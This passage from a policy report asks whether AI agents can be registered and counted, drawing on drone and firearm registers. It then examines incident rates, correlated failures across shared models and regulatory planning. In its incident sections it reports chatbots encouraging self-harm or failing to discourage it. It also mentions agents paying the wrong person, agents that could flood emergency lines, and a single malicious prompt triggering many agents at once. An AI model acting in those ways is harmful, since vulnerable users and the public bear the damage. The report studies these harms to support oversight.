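None of these estimates shows how many drone owners have not registered. The FAA sent its 2025 survey only to registered operators. It invited 321,696 of them, and just under 70,000 replied.

The number of safety-test certificates is also a poor measure of how many recreational flyers evade registration. Recreational flyers must pass the test, and by November 2025 the FAA had issued 1.23 million certificates, more than three times the number of registered flyers. The certificates never expire, though, and people who fly only very light drones for fun have to take the test but don't have to register.

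Since 2024 the FAA has also fully enforced the Remote ID rule, which requires most drones to broadcast an identifier in flight. DroneXL (2026) describes an FAA-funded study that collected these broadcasts at 64 sites. More than 96% of the drones it detected were made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI. According to a passage that Unmanned Airspace quotes, the researchers consider the broadcasts "a scalable tool" for understanding how people use drones.

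Remote ID broadcasts are good evidence about drones that comply, but they can't show how many don't. A roadside camera photographs every passing car, taxed or not, whereas a Remote ID receiver detects only drones that are broadcasting. Researchers could find the share that aren't by placing radar or cameras beside the receivers and counting the drones that the receivers miss. Identifiers on AI agents have the same weakness, and websites have no equivalent of radar that reliably detects agents without identifiers.

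### Remote ID and the police

Remote ID is meant to work as a digital licence plate. A drone with built-in Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifier, its own position and speed, and the pilot's position. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's position. A police officer close enough to receive the signal could use it to find the pilot.

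The signal doesn't include the owner's name, and the FAA's register of owners is not public. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system, police had to send the identifier to an FAA agent to get the name. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the FAA had 25 of these agents for the whole country in January 2024, and they also worked on matters such as drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, while the average flight by a hobbyist with no more than two registered drones lasts 17 minutes, according to the FAA's survey.

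All seven police agencies the auditors asked about this said waiting for an FAA agent would significantly delay their response. Most of the local forces the auditors contacted knew little about Remote ID, and the FAA had given them no guidance on using it. An officer at the scene couldn't match a drone's identifier to the register in time, even though both existed.

That has partly changed. According to GAO's later updates, the FAA had built owner look-up software by January 2026, and it demonstrated a tool for police at a conference in March. The Department of Homeland Security has agreed to use the look-up system, but the Justice Department opted out. Homeland Security's own app was due in August 2025, and GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

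The FAA also can't use Remote ID to count how many drones are in the air. It first proposed requiring drones to also report their positions over the internet, which could have provided a live count, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule because of technical difficulties. It now expects a separate rule on long-distance flights to address this. Operators don't have to report their flights either, so the FAA uses its annual survey to estimate how much they fly.

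### Registering the owner or the aircraft

The FAA has one system that registers owners and another that registers each drone. Registering owners is cheaper and easier for them, and it is enough for the main purpose. If a drone crashes into a crowd, investigators can use the number on its side to find the person responsible, however many drones that person owns.

Owner registration is a poor way to measure a fleet, because each hobbyist has one registration but hobbyists differ widely in how many aircraft they own and how often they fly. In the 2025 survey, hobbyists who flew only drones owned an average of 1.8 aircraft and made 26 flights a year, while those who flew only traditional model aircraft owned an average of 13.5 and made 143 flights.

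Registering every aircraft gives a better count and would help with a recall. But it is more work for owners, who also have to report when they sell or scrap a drone. About a quarter of the entries in the commercial register expired or were cancelled in 2025. The register can also give a wrong impression of how and where drones are used. More than a quarter of the commercial operators surveyed had flown only for fun that year. Some Delaware zip codes have more than 10,000 registered drones each, probably because companies incorporate in Delaware and fly elsewhere.

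Remote ID has pushed the hobbyist system towards a mixture of the two. A hobbyist still registers once but now has to list each drone that has Remote ID built in. Someone with older drones can list one add-on module and move it between them, so one serial number may cover several aircraft. That may be one reason hobbyists had listed an average of only 1.26 aircraft each in 2025, while survey respondents reported 4.9.

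### Which features AI agents share

Some parts of vehicle registration have a reasonable equivalent for agents, but the physical features have none.

| Feature of a car | Closest equivalent for an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number stamped at the factory | Model version, or a digital fingerprint of the model's files | All copies share it |
| Visible plate | Identifier on signed requests | Most websites accept requests without one |
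| Report of each sale | Customer record at a model company | An owner can copy an agent without telling anyone |
| Yearly tax | Bill for using a model | No bill when the model runs on private hardware |
| Compulsory insurance | Liability cover or a bond | No general duty to have either |
| Cameras and police | Checks by platforms and banks | Only some agents log in or make payments |
| Lasting body | None | Many runs last only minutes |
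| Single location | None | One agent can use many services at once |
| High cost of a second one | None | Copying a set-up costs almost nothing |

Payment checks are probably the best of these equivalents. A bank already knows who owns each account and can refuse a transaction before any money moves, whereas a traffic camera only records an offence. Platform checks work similarly for agents that need to log in. But an agent can read and write a great deal without going through any check, whereas a car can hardly go anywhere without using a public road.

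Billing records could help a regulator remove register entries for agents that are no longer running. If customers pay for each use of a model, the charges stop when the agent stops running. Car tax is less useful for this purpose, because a keeper can go on paying it for a car that never leaves the garage.

Insurance would help less with counting. Motor insurers often price each car separately, so their records list individual vehicles. An insurer covering a company's agents would more likely write one policy for all of them, since the company might start thousands of instances a day. The insurer's records would show who was responsible for the agents and perhaps how much work they did.

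AI agents lack a car's physical features, which makes penalties harder to enforce and false registrations easier to make. When officials clamp a car, the owner loses the use of something expensive. If a platform blocks an agent, its owner can start an identical one within seconds, so a penalty has to fall on the owner's account or money to have much effect. The cost of a car also makes false registrations rare, because few people will buy one just to add an entry to the register, whereas registering a nonexistent agent costs only the fee.

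Police can catch copied plates because a car can be in only one place at a time. If cameras read the same plate in London and Edinburgh within ten minutes, at least one of the plates must be fake. This test doesn't work for agents, because one company's genuine identifier might appear at a bank, an airline and fifty shops in the same second. A service could issue a new code for each session to make copying harder, but it would still have to trust whoever holds the key.

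Recalls would work very differently for agents. A model company that found a dangerous fault could replace the model on its own servers and so reach every agent using it there without contacting owners. The completion rate could be close to 100%, far higher than for cars. If people had downloaded an open-weight model, the company would have no list of copies and no way to change them. It could publish a warning, but nobody could calculate a completion rate.

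The FAA's system for hobbyists therefore suits agents better than a car register does. A deployer could register once, use the same number for all its agents, and list only long-lived set-ups or those with access to anything sensitive. The regulator would still have to estimate how many agents each deployer runs. The FAA's high estimate for recreational drones is nearly five times its low one, even though most registered hobbyists own fewer than twenty aircraft. Deployers range from a person with one assistant to Microsoft with 500,000 agents, so a survey average would be much less reliable for agents.

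## Firearm registration

Guns are a closer match than cars for the agents that a regulator would find hardest to count, the ones people run privately on their own computers. A rifle can be kept at home for fifty years and still work without anyone outside the house seeing it, while a car is of little use unless it is driven on public roads, with plates on it. Canada and New Zealand both tried to register ordinary rifles and shotguns and gave up, and New Zealand is now trying again.

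### Canada's long-gun register

Canadians had been registering handguns since the 1930s. In 1995, Parliament passed the Firearms Act, which required every gun owner to have a licence by the start of 2001 and to register every rifle and shotgun ("long guns") by the start of 2003.

Canada's Department of Justice told Parliament that the programme would cost $119 million to set up and that fees would bring in $117 million. By 2000, it expected to have spent at least $1 billion and collected $140 million by the end of 2004–05, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The regulations came late, the government cut and refunded fees, and five provinces refused to run the programme, so federal officials had to build their own system in those provinces. The office's follow-up audit, *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006),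 put the net cost at $946 million by March 2005. Work on a replacement computer system began before the law it had to implement was in place, and the system was expected to cost at least $90 million.

The billion dollars paid for licensing about two million owners as well as for the register, though people often quote it as the price of the register alone. In 2004 the government capped spending on registration at $25 million a year, about 30% of the whole programme's annual budget two years later.

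The government had estimated that Canada had 7.9 million guns and 2.46 million owners. By early 2004 the programme had registered almost 7 million guns and licensed almost 2 million people, according to a government statement on openparliament.ca. If the estimates were right, that was up to 89% of the guns and 81% of the owners. But nobody had counted the guns, and if there were actually 10 million, the register had only about 70% of them.

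Officials let owners register guns without anyone checking the details, to spare them trouble. When checks began, 10% to 12% of the records proved inaccurate, the audit official Peter Kasurak told a parliamentary committee, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He thought the wrong addresses were perhaps the most serious problem. A gun keeps the same serial number for life, but the address on file becomes wrong when its owner moves. Almost everything on file about an AI agent can change within a month, including the model, the permissions and the employee in charge.

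By 2011, police systems were querying the database more than 10,000 times a day. This is weak evidence that registration was useful, because some forces' computers sent a query automatically whenever an officer looked up a name or address. The database also held licences, so an officer might learn only that somebody had a licence, which the police could have known without registering any rifles.

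Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun register in April 2012. The Conservative government argued that the register burdened hunters and farmers and did little about criminals. The law ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec sued to keep its share but lost in the Supreme Court in 2015. Owners still need licences, and handguns must still be registered.

### New Zealand's second attempt

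New Zealand began registering guns to named owners in 1920. Police later kept much of the register on paper in 16 indexes around the country, and a police study found errors in 66% of entries. Newbold's *The 1997 Review of Firearms Control* recounts that Parliament dropped registration for ordinary rifles and shotguns in 1983. Police instead vetted owners and gave them licences for life. For the next forty years, police knew roughly who could own a gun but not how many guns each person had.

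The new register followed the attacks on two Christchurch mosques in March 2019, in which a gunman killed 51 people. It opened in June 2023, and licence holders have until mid-2028 to join. Most don't have to register until a triggering event, such as moving house, renewing a licence or buying a gun. Buying ammunition has also been a trigger since June 2025. The minister responsible had wanted to delay that trigger until December 2026 so that trust in the register could grow, according to the New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement Purchase of ammunition as an activating circumstance*.

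The register contained 715,982 guns by the end of August 2026, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard August 2026* (2026). New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reported in June that 63% of licence holders had joined, with an average of five guns each, and forecast 1.1 million guns by the deadline. The forecast simply multiplies that average by the 219,955 licence holders. It could easily be too high, because frequent gun buyers are likely to have joined early.

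In May 2025, only 29% of the people on the register had joined without a trigger, according to New Zealand Police's *Review of Firearms Registry finds public safety benefits and recommends it continue* (2025). The police also reported that about 99% of those who registered after a trigger did so on time, but that figure leaves out anyone who moved house and never registered.

### Estimating guns without a register

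Calculating what share of guns are registered requires an estimate of the total. Okur (2025), in *Estimation of Civilian-held Firearms in New Zealand*, produced one for the country's gun regulator. Okur started with an official review's figure of about a million guns for 1880 to 1996, based mainly on customs records, and added later lawful imports. Okur then subtracted the 61,441 guns that the government had bought back or collected under an amnesty, which left 1.58 million, and took off 1% for guns that had worn out or gone missing, which left 1.56 million. On that estimate, 46% of the country's guns were registered in August.

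Okur subtracts the 1% from the final total once, but one of the American researchers Okur cites for this rate applied it every year. Losing 1% a year since 1996 would leave roughly 1.25 million guns, and the register would have 57% of them. If the police forecast is right, the number still missing at the deadline would fall from about 460,000 to about 150,000. Neither method is clearly correct, and the gun researcher Aaron Karp told Okur that any such rate is a guess.

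Karp's own estimates are for the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva that covers countries with and without registers. It combines registration statistics, household surveys and expert opinion, and where a country has none of these, it bases its estimate on similar countries. The estimates can be badly wrong. Okur cites a comparison for the United States in which the Survey's figures implied an increase of 123 million guns between 2011 and 2017, while official sales data showed 92 million.

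Household surveys depend on people telling a stranger about their guns. In a telephone survey in 2004–05, 16.6% of New Zealand households reported having a gun, but only about half of those approached took part. Surveys of volunteers are even less reliable. An online survey of mostly licensed owners found a median of about eight guns each, well above the register's average of five, presumably because keen shooters were more likely to answer.

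Several published estimates put the number of firearms in New Zealand between 1.2 and 1.5 million, but they are not all independent. Okur traced many of them to the police, sometimes through newspaper stories that cited other estimates. Forecasts of a billion AI agents have spread in much the same way.

### Whether registration reduced harm

The Canadian law is the most obvious test of registration, but it also tightened licensing and screening, so the effect of registration is hard to isolate. A 2011 study by Étienne Blais and colleagues compared provinces from 1974 to 2004 and found fewer gun homicides after the 1995 Act than other factors would explain. Their data end two years after the deadline for registering long guns, so they provide little evidence about the completed register.

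A year later Caillin Langmann, an emergency physician, published an analysis of national figures up to 2008. Using three statistical methods, he looked separately at the introduction of compulsory licensing and of compulsory long-gun registration, and found no significant fall in gun homicides or killings of spouses after either. His analysis comes closer to testing the register itself, though six years of figures for one country could miss a modest effect. Gun homicides rose in the decade after Canada abolished the long-gun register, but largely because of handguns, which owners still had to register.

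American evidence is more favourable to registration, but it is also hard to separate the effect of registration from that of licensing. In 2001 Daniel Webster and colleagues traced where guns used in crime in 25 US cities were first sold. In cities whose states required both licensing and registration, about 34% of these guns came from dealers in the same state, compared with 84% where the state required neither. The laws probably made local guns harder for criminals to get. However, criminals in the strict states were evidently bringing guns in from elsewhere, and the study did not measure whether fewer people were shot.

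A 2025 review by New Zealand's Ministry of Justice found that the country's register would be justified if it prevented two deaths a year. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for gun policy, called this "speculative and unsupported by evidence", according to RNZ's *Firearms registry is keeping NZers safe* (2025). She was right that a break-even figure isn't evidence that the register saves anyone, but such evidence would be almost impossible to get. New Zealand averaged 54 gun deaths a year between 2000 and 2015, about 40 of them suicides, according to the Royal Commission of Inquiry's *The extent to which evaluation is called for*. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about seven. Even a comparison of the ten years before the register with the ten years after could easily be off by three deaths a year in either direction, so a real saving of two would not show up.

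Newbold examined the shootings that had led to New Zealand's 1997 review of gun law and concluded that none of the review's main proposals, including registration, would have prevented them. Most of the gunmen had no licence and had stolen the gun or taken it from a relative. The Christchurch attacker did have a licence, but he owned six guns, which the Royal Commission described as not unusual, so the number recorded on a register would have been unlikely to draw attention to him. Massacres are a poor test of registration, however, because its supporters mostly hope to slow the steady flow of guns from licensed owners to criminals.

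There is some evidence that licensing and registration together make guns harder for criminals to get, but very little evidence, for or against, on the effect of registration alone. A government that promised measurable safety benefits from a register of AI agents would be going well beyond the evidence from guns.

### Tracing a gun and knowing the total

Police need a gun's serial number and a matching record to trace it. In an opinion piece in the NZ Herald, the Firearms Safety Authority cited a check of more than 7,100 seized and surrendered guns in police armouries. About 69% had a serial number, 28% had no visible number, and the number had been removed from under 3%. The Authority was responding to critics who say criminals simply file the numbers off.

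That answers the critics, but police can use a gun's number to find its owner only if the gun is registered. If the register has 46% of all guns, and the seized guns were as likely as any others to be on it, police could match about a third of the seized guns to an owner. The real share is probably lower, because many guns reached criminals before 2023. Even a match may lead police only to a burglary victim.

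Records of individual guns can also expose "straw buyers", licence holders who buy guns to pass them on to gangs. An investigator looks for someone who keeps buying guns but no longer has them. Before the register, investigators had to type in hundreds of thousands of sales records to do this. None of this requires knowing how many guns are in the country.

The total mattered a great deal in 2019, when New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns and offered to buy them back. The police thought there were between 55,000 and 240,000 banned guns, and the government set aside $150 million for compensation. Owners handed in or modified about 61,000, which could be all of the banned guns or a quarter of them. The Office of the Auditor-General could not determine whether the scheme was value for money (*Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, 2020). More spending on estimates would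 have helped only a little, because the customs categories didn't match the ban and an owner could turn a legal gun into a banned one by adding a part. An AI agent's owner can change its legal category even more easily, by giving it access to a bank account.

### Who stays off the register

The police did have records of one group of banned guns, the about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics that had needed special permission since 1992. They telephoned the owners, and by February 2020 they had accounted for 95% of these guns.

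Those were only the guns that owners had declared. Newbold reports that New Zealand had at least 15,000 military-style semi-automatics in 1992, when owners had to get the special licence, convert the gun or get rid of it. Owners registered only 6,500. Some of the rest were no doubt converted or sold abroad, but Newbold found that most of those on the black market had gone "underground" at that point. When police randomly checked licensed owners in 1997, every owner they checked was storing the guns properly. A regulator who looked only at listed owners would have concluded that the law was working perfectly.

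Fear of confiscation can also deter owners from registering. When the 1997 review proposed registering every gun again, many owners saw it as a step towards losing their guns, and the review warned that a great many would probably refuse to comply. Their fear was not unreasonable, because when the ban came in 2019, the police could contact the owners they had on file, although the government did pay those owners. Companies may have similar worries about registering agents, since a government could later use a list made for accident investigations to tax or ban the agents.

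New Zealand has tried to reassure gun owners. Since September 2026, a regulator separate from the police has held the register (Xinhua, *New Zealand's new firearms laws take effect*, 2026). The new law also restricts what information the regulator may put in the register. It is too early to tell whether more people will register as a result.

Some gun owners will stay off the register. The number of active licences fell by nearly 11,000 between May 2025 and August 2026. Many of those licence holders will have died or given up shooting, but the police measure enrolment as a share of current licence holders, so anyone who let a licence lapse and kept the guns is no longer counted. The register could reach 100% enrolment partly because reluctant owners had let their licences lapse.

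Others never had a licence. A critical article in the Otago Daily Times, *Firearm registration laws not hitting system's intended targets*, suggests that as many as 20,000 people may hold up to 200,000 illicit guns. If so, a register with 1.1 million guns would cover about 85% of the total but very few of the ones the police most want to find. Forsyth, who opposes the register, points out that the 1997 review said the benefits of registration would shrink considerably if compliance fell below 90%. No single percentage can settle how useful a register is, because the missing guns are so unlike the registered ones. Likewise, a register that covered 90% of AI agents could omit nearly every agent set up to commit fraud.

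### Where agents differ from guns

New Zealand needs five years to register its guns because old guns stay in circulation. Most running agents finish within minutes or hours, so unregistered ones soon disappear. If model companies had to register every business customer that runs agents, starting with new accounts and adding old ones as their contracts came up for renewal, the backlog might be gone in a year or two. Downloaded open-weight models are more like old guns, since they keep working as long as somebody has a computer to run them.

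Guns also can't copy themselves. Home manufacture has narrowed this difference between guns and agents a little. In one week of October 2026, New Zealand police seized 67 guns and 1,489 3D-printed gun parts, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). But someone still has to print and assemble each gun, and when the police crush a rifle, there is one fewer in the country. The owner of an agent can delete it in front of an inspector and restore a copy that afternoon, so a buy-back of agents wouldn't reliably reduce their number.

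On the other hand, most agents can't run without a continuing service. The closest equivalent for guns is ammunition, which is why New Zealand uses ammunition sales to bring owners onto the register. A farmer might buy a box of cartridges once a year, whereas an agent on a company's model has to send the company a request for every step it takes. The company can require customers to identify themselves and can stop the agent at any moment. The exception is an agent on a private copy of an open-weight model, which needs no continuing service except electricity.

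## Oversight tasks that depend on a number

When New Zealand's government had to set aside money to buy back the guns it had banned, it needed to know how many there were. Regulators of AI agents will also face some tasks in which a wrong number leads to a wrong decision. But the number they need is seldom the total number of agents, and some tasks require far more precision than others.

### Incident rates

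Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports in a year of agents paying the wrong person. If agents made payments in one million runs that year, that is one report for every 20,000 runs. If they made payments in 100 million runs, it is one for every two million, and other problems are probably more urgent. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes the missing number of runs as the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

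The reports also leave out incidents that nobody noticed or mentioned. A better formula is:

incidents per run = reports ÷ (share of incidents reported × runs)

If people report between 5% and 50% of incidents, the 50 reports represent between 100 and 1,000 incidents. If there were between 1 million and 100 million runs, the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 incidents per million runs, because the tenfold uncertainty about reporting multiplies the hundredfold uncertainty about runs.

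The regulator only needs a count of runs that is accurate to within 20% or 30%, because chance alone makes 50 reports in a year compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 37 to 66. Once it has that, it would do better to find out what share of incidents people report than to refine the count.

The share of incidents that a database captures can be very unstable. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, and these reports can be used to check less complete records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the official figure reached 22. The two series barely moved together (their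 correlation was 0.12), so multiplying the database's counts by a fixed number would not correct them. Stein and colleagues warn, however, that a duty to report misuse may encourage companies to detect less of it.

Few datasets on language models measure exposure. One of the best examples concerns chatbots, not agents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applies that percentage to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots.

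| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by almost half. A regulator with only the database would have seen a sixfold increase and no sign that the rate had fallen.

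Both estimates use the same user numbers, so the fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from these tests that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025 and only 8% by the last three months of the year. The tests used especially difficult conversations, so the true rates were probably lower in both years. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a probability of only about 59% that use had risen while the harm rate fell.

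*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, makes a broader attempt with weaker data. It combines news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and other records into an index of incidents, and compares this with an index of users, messages, tokens and spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose about 3.8-fold and usage about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The report found a much smaller improvement when it compared two figures from the same company: OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, a fall of only about 12% in moderation figures per message. Moderation figures partly reflect how hard a company looks for violations, so neither result is a reliable accident rate.

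The choice of unit can change the rate as much as the data can. Santoro discusses three possible denominators for AI in hospitals: model outputs, clinical decisions the model informs, and patient encounters that involve AI. Suppose AI errors harm ten patients in 1,000 hospital stays, and each stay involves 20 AI-assisted decisions and 300 model outputs. The rate is then one harmed patient per 100 stays, per 2,000 decisions or per 30,000 outputs. A company that could choose would presumably publish the rate per output, because it looks the lowest.

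A regulator can detect some harms only by combining records from many companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of biased hiring agents. If an agent shortlists 10% of applicants from one group and 8% of equally good applicants from another, a study needs about 3,200 applicants from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An employer with 200 applicants would almost certainly miss it. The regulator needs the number of hiring decisions for each group. According to Santoro, nobody knows that number, even though an estimated 99% of the largest American companies use software to track applicants.

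The companies that report the incidents would be the best source for most of these rates. A regulator could add a question to the incident form asking how many runs of the same kind the company had that year. California similarly collects collision and mileage data from the same companies. Few AI companies currently have to fill in such a form. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's AI incident law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and very severe events. The EU's rules are broader, but they don't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack the activity logs and tool details that would show what kind of run went wrong, so they can't fill the gap.

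### When no failures have occurred

A regulator may also have to judge an agent that has never had a serious failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance is 5% when np is about 3. So after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about:

3 ÷ n

A developer whose agent has passed 3,000 tests without a failure can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. If people then run the agent ten million times a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day.

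The insurer from earlier sections handles 3,000 claims a day, or about 1.1 million a year. If it has gone a year without a disastrous payment, the upper limit on the rate of such payments is about 2.7 per million claims. But if its staff would notice only one such payment in ten, the limit is ten times higher, at about 27 per million.

The rule explains why it takes so long to prove that self-driving cars are safe. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was below the American average of 1.26 per 100 million miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly estimates that such comparisons require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, far more than most reporting schemes capture.

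An error of 20% in the number of runs hardly matters here, because it changes the limit by about the same proportion. Whether the runs were independent matters far more. A developer who runs the same easy test 3,000 times learns much less than one who runs 3,000 different tests.

### Failures that agents share

Runs are often not independent, because many agents use the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that when all the agents in a system share a model, a single malicious prompt or unusual case can trigger them all at once.

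Suppose there are n agents, each with probability p of failing on a given day, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ. Then:

variance of total failures = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance when agents fail independently. The part inside accounts for the correlation between each agent and all the others, so even a tiny correlation has a large effect on the variance when there are many agents.

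If one million agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, an average of 100 fail each day, whatever the correlation between failures. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 10, and nearly every day has between 70 and 130 failures. If the correlation between any two agents' failures (ρ) is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 316.

Very different patterns can produce that figure. About 1,100 agents might fail together on one day in eleven, with no failures on the other days. Or about 99 might fail independently on an ordinary day, and a shared fault might stop another 100,000 about once every 270 years. The average and standard deviation are the same in both cases, but the second would call for much more serious emergency plans.

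Shared faults also make a clean record less reassuring. In the first pattern, a regulator can infer almost nothing about Tuesday from a million successful runs on Monday. The regulator therefore has to apply the 3/n rule to days instead of runs, and after 30 days without a failure, bad days could still be as common as one in ten.

How much harm a single failure could do depends on how many agents use the same model. Suppose a faulty update stops every agent on one model. In an economy with one million agents, 60% of them on that model, 600,000 would stop. In an economy with two million agents and no more than 10% on any one model, at most 200,000 would stop. A regulator who knew only the total number of agents in each economy would think the second was at greater risk.

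Market shares affect ordinary variation too. If agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.001 and agents on different models have none, the average correlation is roughly 0.001 multiplied by the sum of the squared market shares. That sum is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration. Dividing the million agents equally among ten models lowers the index from 1 to 0.1 and the standard deviation from 316 to about 100. If all the agents ran on one model, doubling their number would raise the standard deviation from 316 to about 630.

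Different models probably do not fail independently, however. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard problems. Language models seem to show a similar pattern. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company.

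Those results may not apply to real markets or other kinds of work. But if agents on different models had even half the correlation of agents on the same model, dividing them among ten models would reduce the standard deviation only to about 235. A regulator should therefore not only measure the leading models' market shares but also test the models on the same difficult cases to see how often they fail together.

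Researchers also disagree about how harmful it is for everyone to use the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in which each decision-maker sensibly chooses the same scoring rule but society does worse than it would with noisier, independent judgements. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) partly defend shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, arguing that a single system that combines many algorithms can do at least as well as using each of them separately. Their argument seems right for the decisions they have in mind, such as hiring and lending. It is less reassuring about outages, because a faulty update could still stop the combined system everywhere at once.

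### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market, a figure from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Elsewhere they call it a share of deployments, which could be quite different. Even if the figure is right, each company could have about 27%, or one could have 60% and the others 10% each. The largest possible failure at a single company would be more than twice as big in the second case.

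For agents specifically, Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many rely on the same model companies, cloud providers or tools. They also give two reasons why the danger may be smaller than the 80% suggests. Each company runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most developers of AI applications keep a second company's model ready as a backup. A backup is useful when the main model stops working, but less so when that model keeps running and makes mistakes that nobody notices.

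In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers and more correlated markets among the ways AI could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. According to *How are AI agents used?*, some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few language models. This is easier than finding the shares for the whole economy, because a financial regulator knows which banks it supervises and can ask each one.

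The same study mentions the possibility of "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw money from a bank at once. The risk depends on how much money the agents could move. Suppose a bank has $1.5 billion in cash. Ten thousand agents that each control $200,000 could withdraw $2 billion, more than the bank has, while a million agents that each control $100 could withdraw only $100 million. The bank could estimate the total by adding up the balances of accounts that agents can access. Even if the $2 billion estimate were 25% too high, the agents could still withdraw more than the bank has.

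### Legal thresholds

Laws often apply only to companies above a certain size. For example, the EU's threshold for large online platforms is 45 million users, and the draft AI AGENT Act's is 50 million American customers or subscribers. The regulator needs each company's own figure, and that figure must be more precise the closer the company is to the threshold. If a count could be off by 10% either way, a regulator applying the EU rule can classify any company that reports fewer than about 40 million or more than 50 million users, but has to look closely at those in between.

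A threshold based on the number of agents would work badly. The insurer could report one agent, 12 agents or 15,000 agents a day, depending on the definition, and a company near the limit could combine several agents into one to stay below it. Users, revenue and money handled are harder to manipulate, and auditors already know how to check the last two.

A few thresholds would depend on the total number of agents. If a law put extra duties on any model that ran more than 20% of the agents in hospitals, the regulator would have to know how many agents hospitals used. Suppose a model company reported 30,000 hospital agents. Its share would be 30% if there were 100,000 in total and 15% if there were 200,000. The law would be easier to enforce if the threshold were based on the share of hospitals using the model, because health departments already have lists of hospitals.

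### Emergency planning

Planners need to know how much extra work would fall on other systems if a major model or cloud company failed. Suppose one company runs 60% of agents and two others run 20% each. If the first fails and its customers switch evenly to the other two, each must handle 2.5 times its normal load. If planners had wrongly estimated the shares at 40%, 30% and 30%, they would expect only about 1.7 times the normal load, and the backups might fail as well.

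These calculations should use the busiest hour, not the daily average. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask model companies how many minutes a month their services are unavailable, much as Britain's financial regulator monitors payment companies. Records of past outages would also show how many customers switched to a backup.

Agents could also overwhelm a service by using it. *How are AI agents used?* mentions that agents able to make phone calls could flood emergency lines. If a call centre can take 100 calls at a time, either 10,000 or a million agents would block it. Planners therefore need a way to limit automated calls, and knowing which number of agents might ring would not help them.

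Insurers can use rougher figures, but they need them for much rarer events. Trout and colleagues want the Bank of England and others to develop disaster scenarios that include the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. Nobody has the data to estimate these losses precisely, and an answer within a factor of three would be an achievement. For now, insurers exclude large failures at model companies or limit cover to tens of millions of dollars.

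During an emergency, fresh reports are more useful than an annual estimate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended in 2024 that the government use incident reports to coordinate its response to major incidents where speed is critical.

### Staffing a regulator

The number of investigators a regulator needs depends on how many cases it takes on and how long each one lasts:

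investigators = cases a year × hours per case ÷ working hours a year

A regulator that handles 200 cases a year, at 40 hours each, needs five investigators working 1,600 hours a year. It would need 18 if each case took as much work as the Hugging Face break-in, for which three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises. At eight hours a day, that is about 144 hours between them.

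Last year's caseload is a better guide to staffing than the number of agents. The number of agents could double without adding cases if each became half as likely to cause an incident. An estimate within about 25% is enough for an annual budget, since the regulator can hire more people or pay outside researchers if cases rise.

Shared failures complicate this, because one faulty update could produce thousands of reports in a day. The regulator might need only one investigation to find the cause, but it would still need people to answer everyone who filed a report. It may also have trouble finding specialists. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise when many agents interact.

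### Labour statistics

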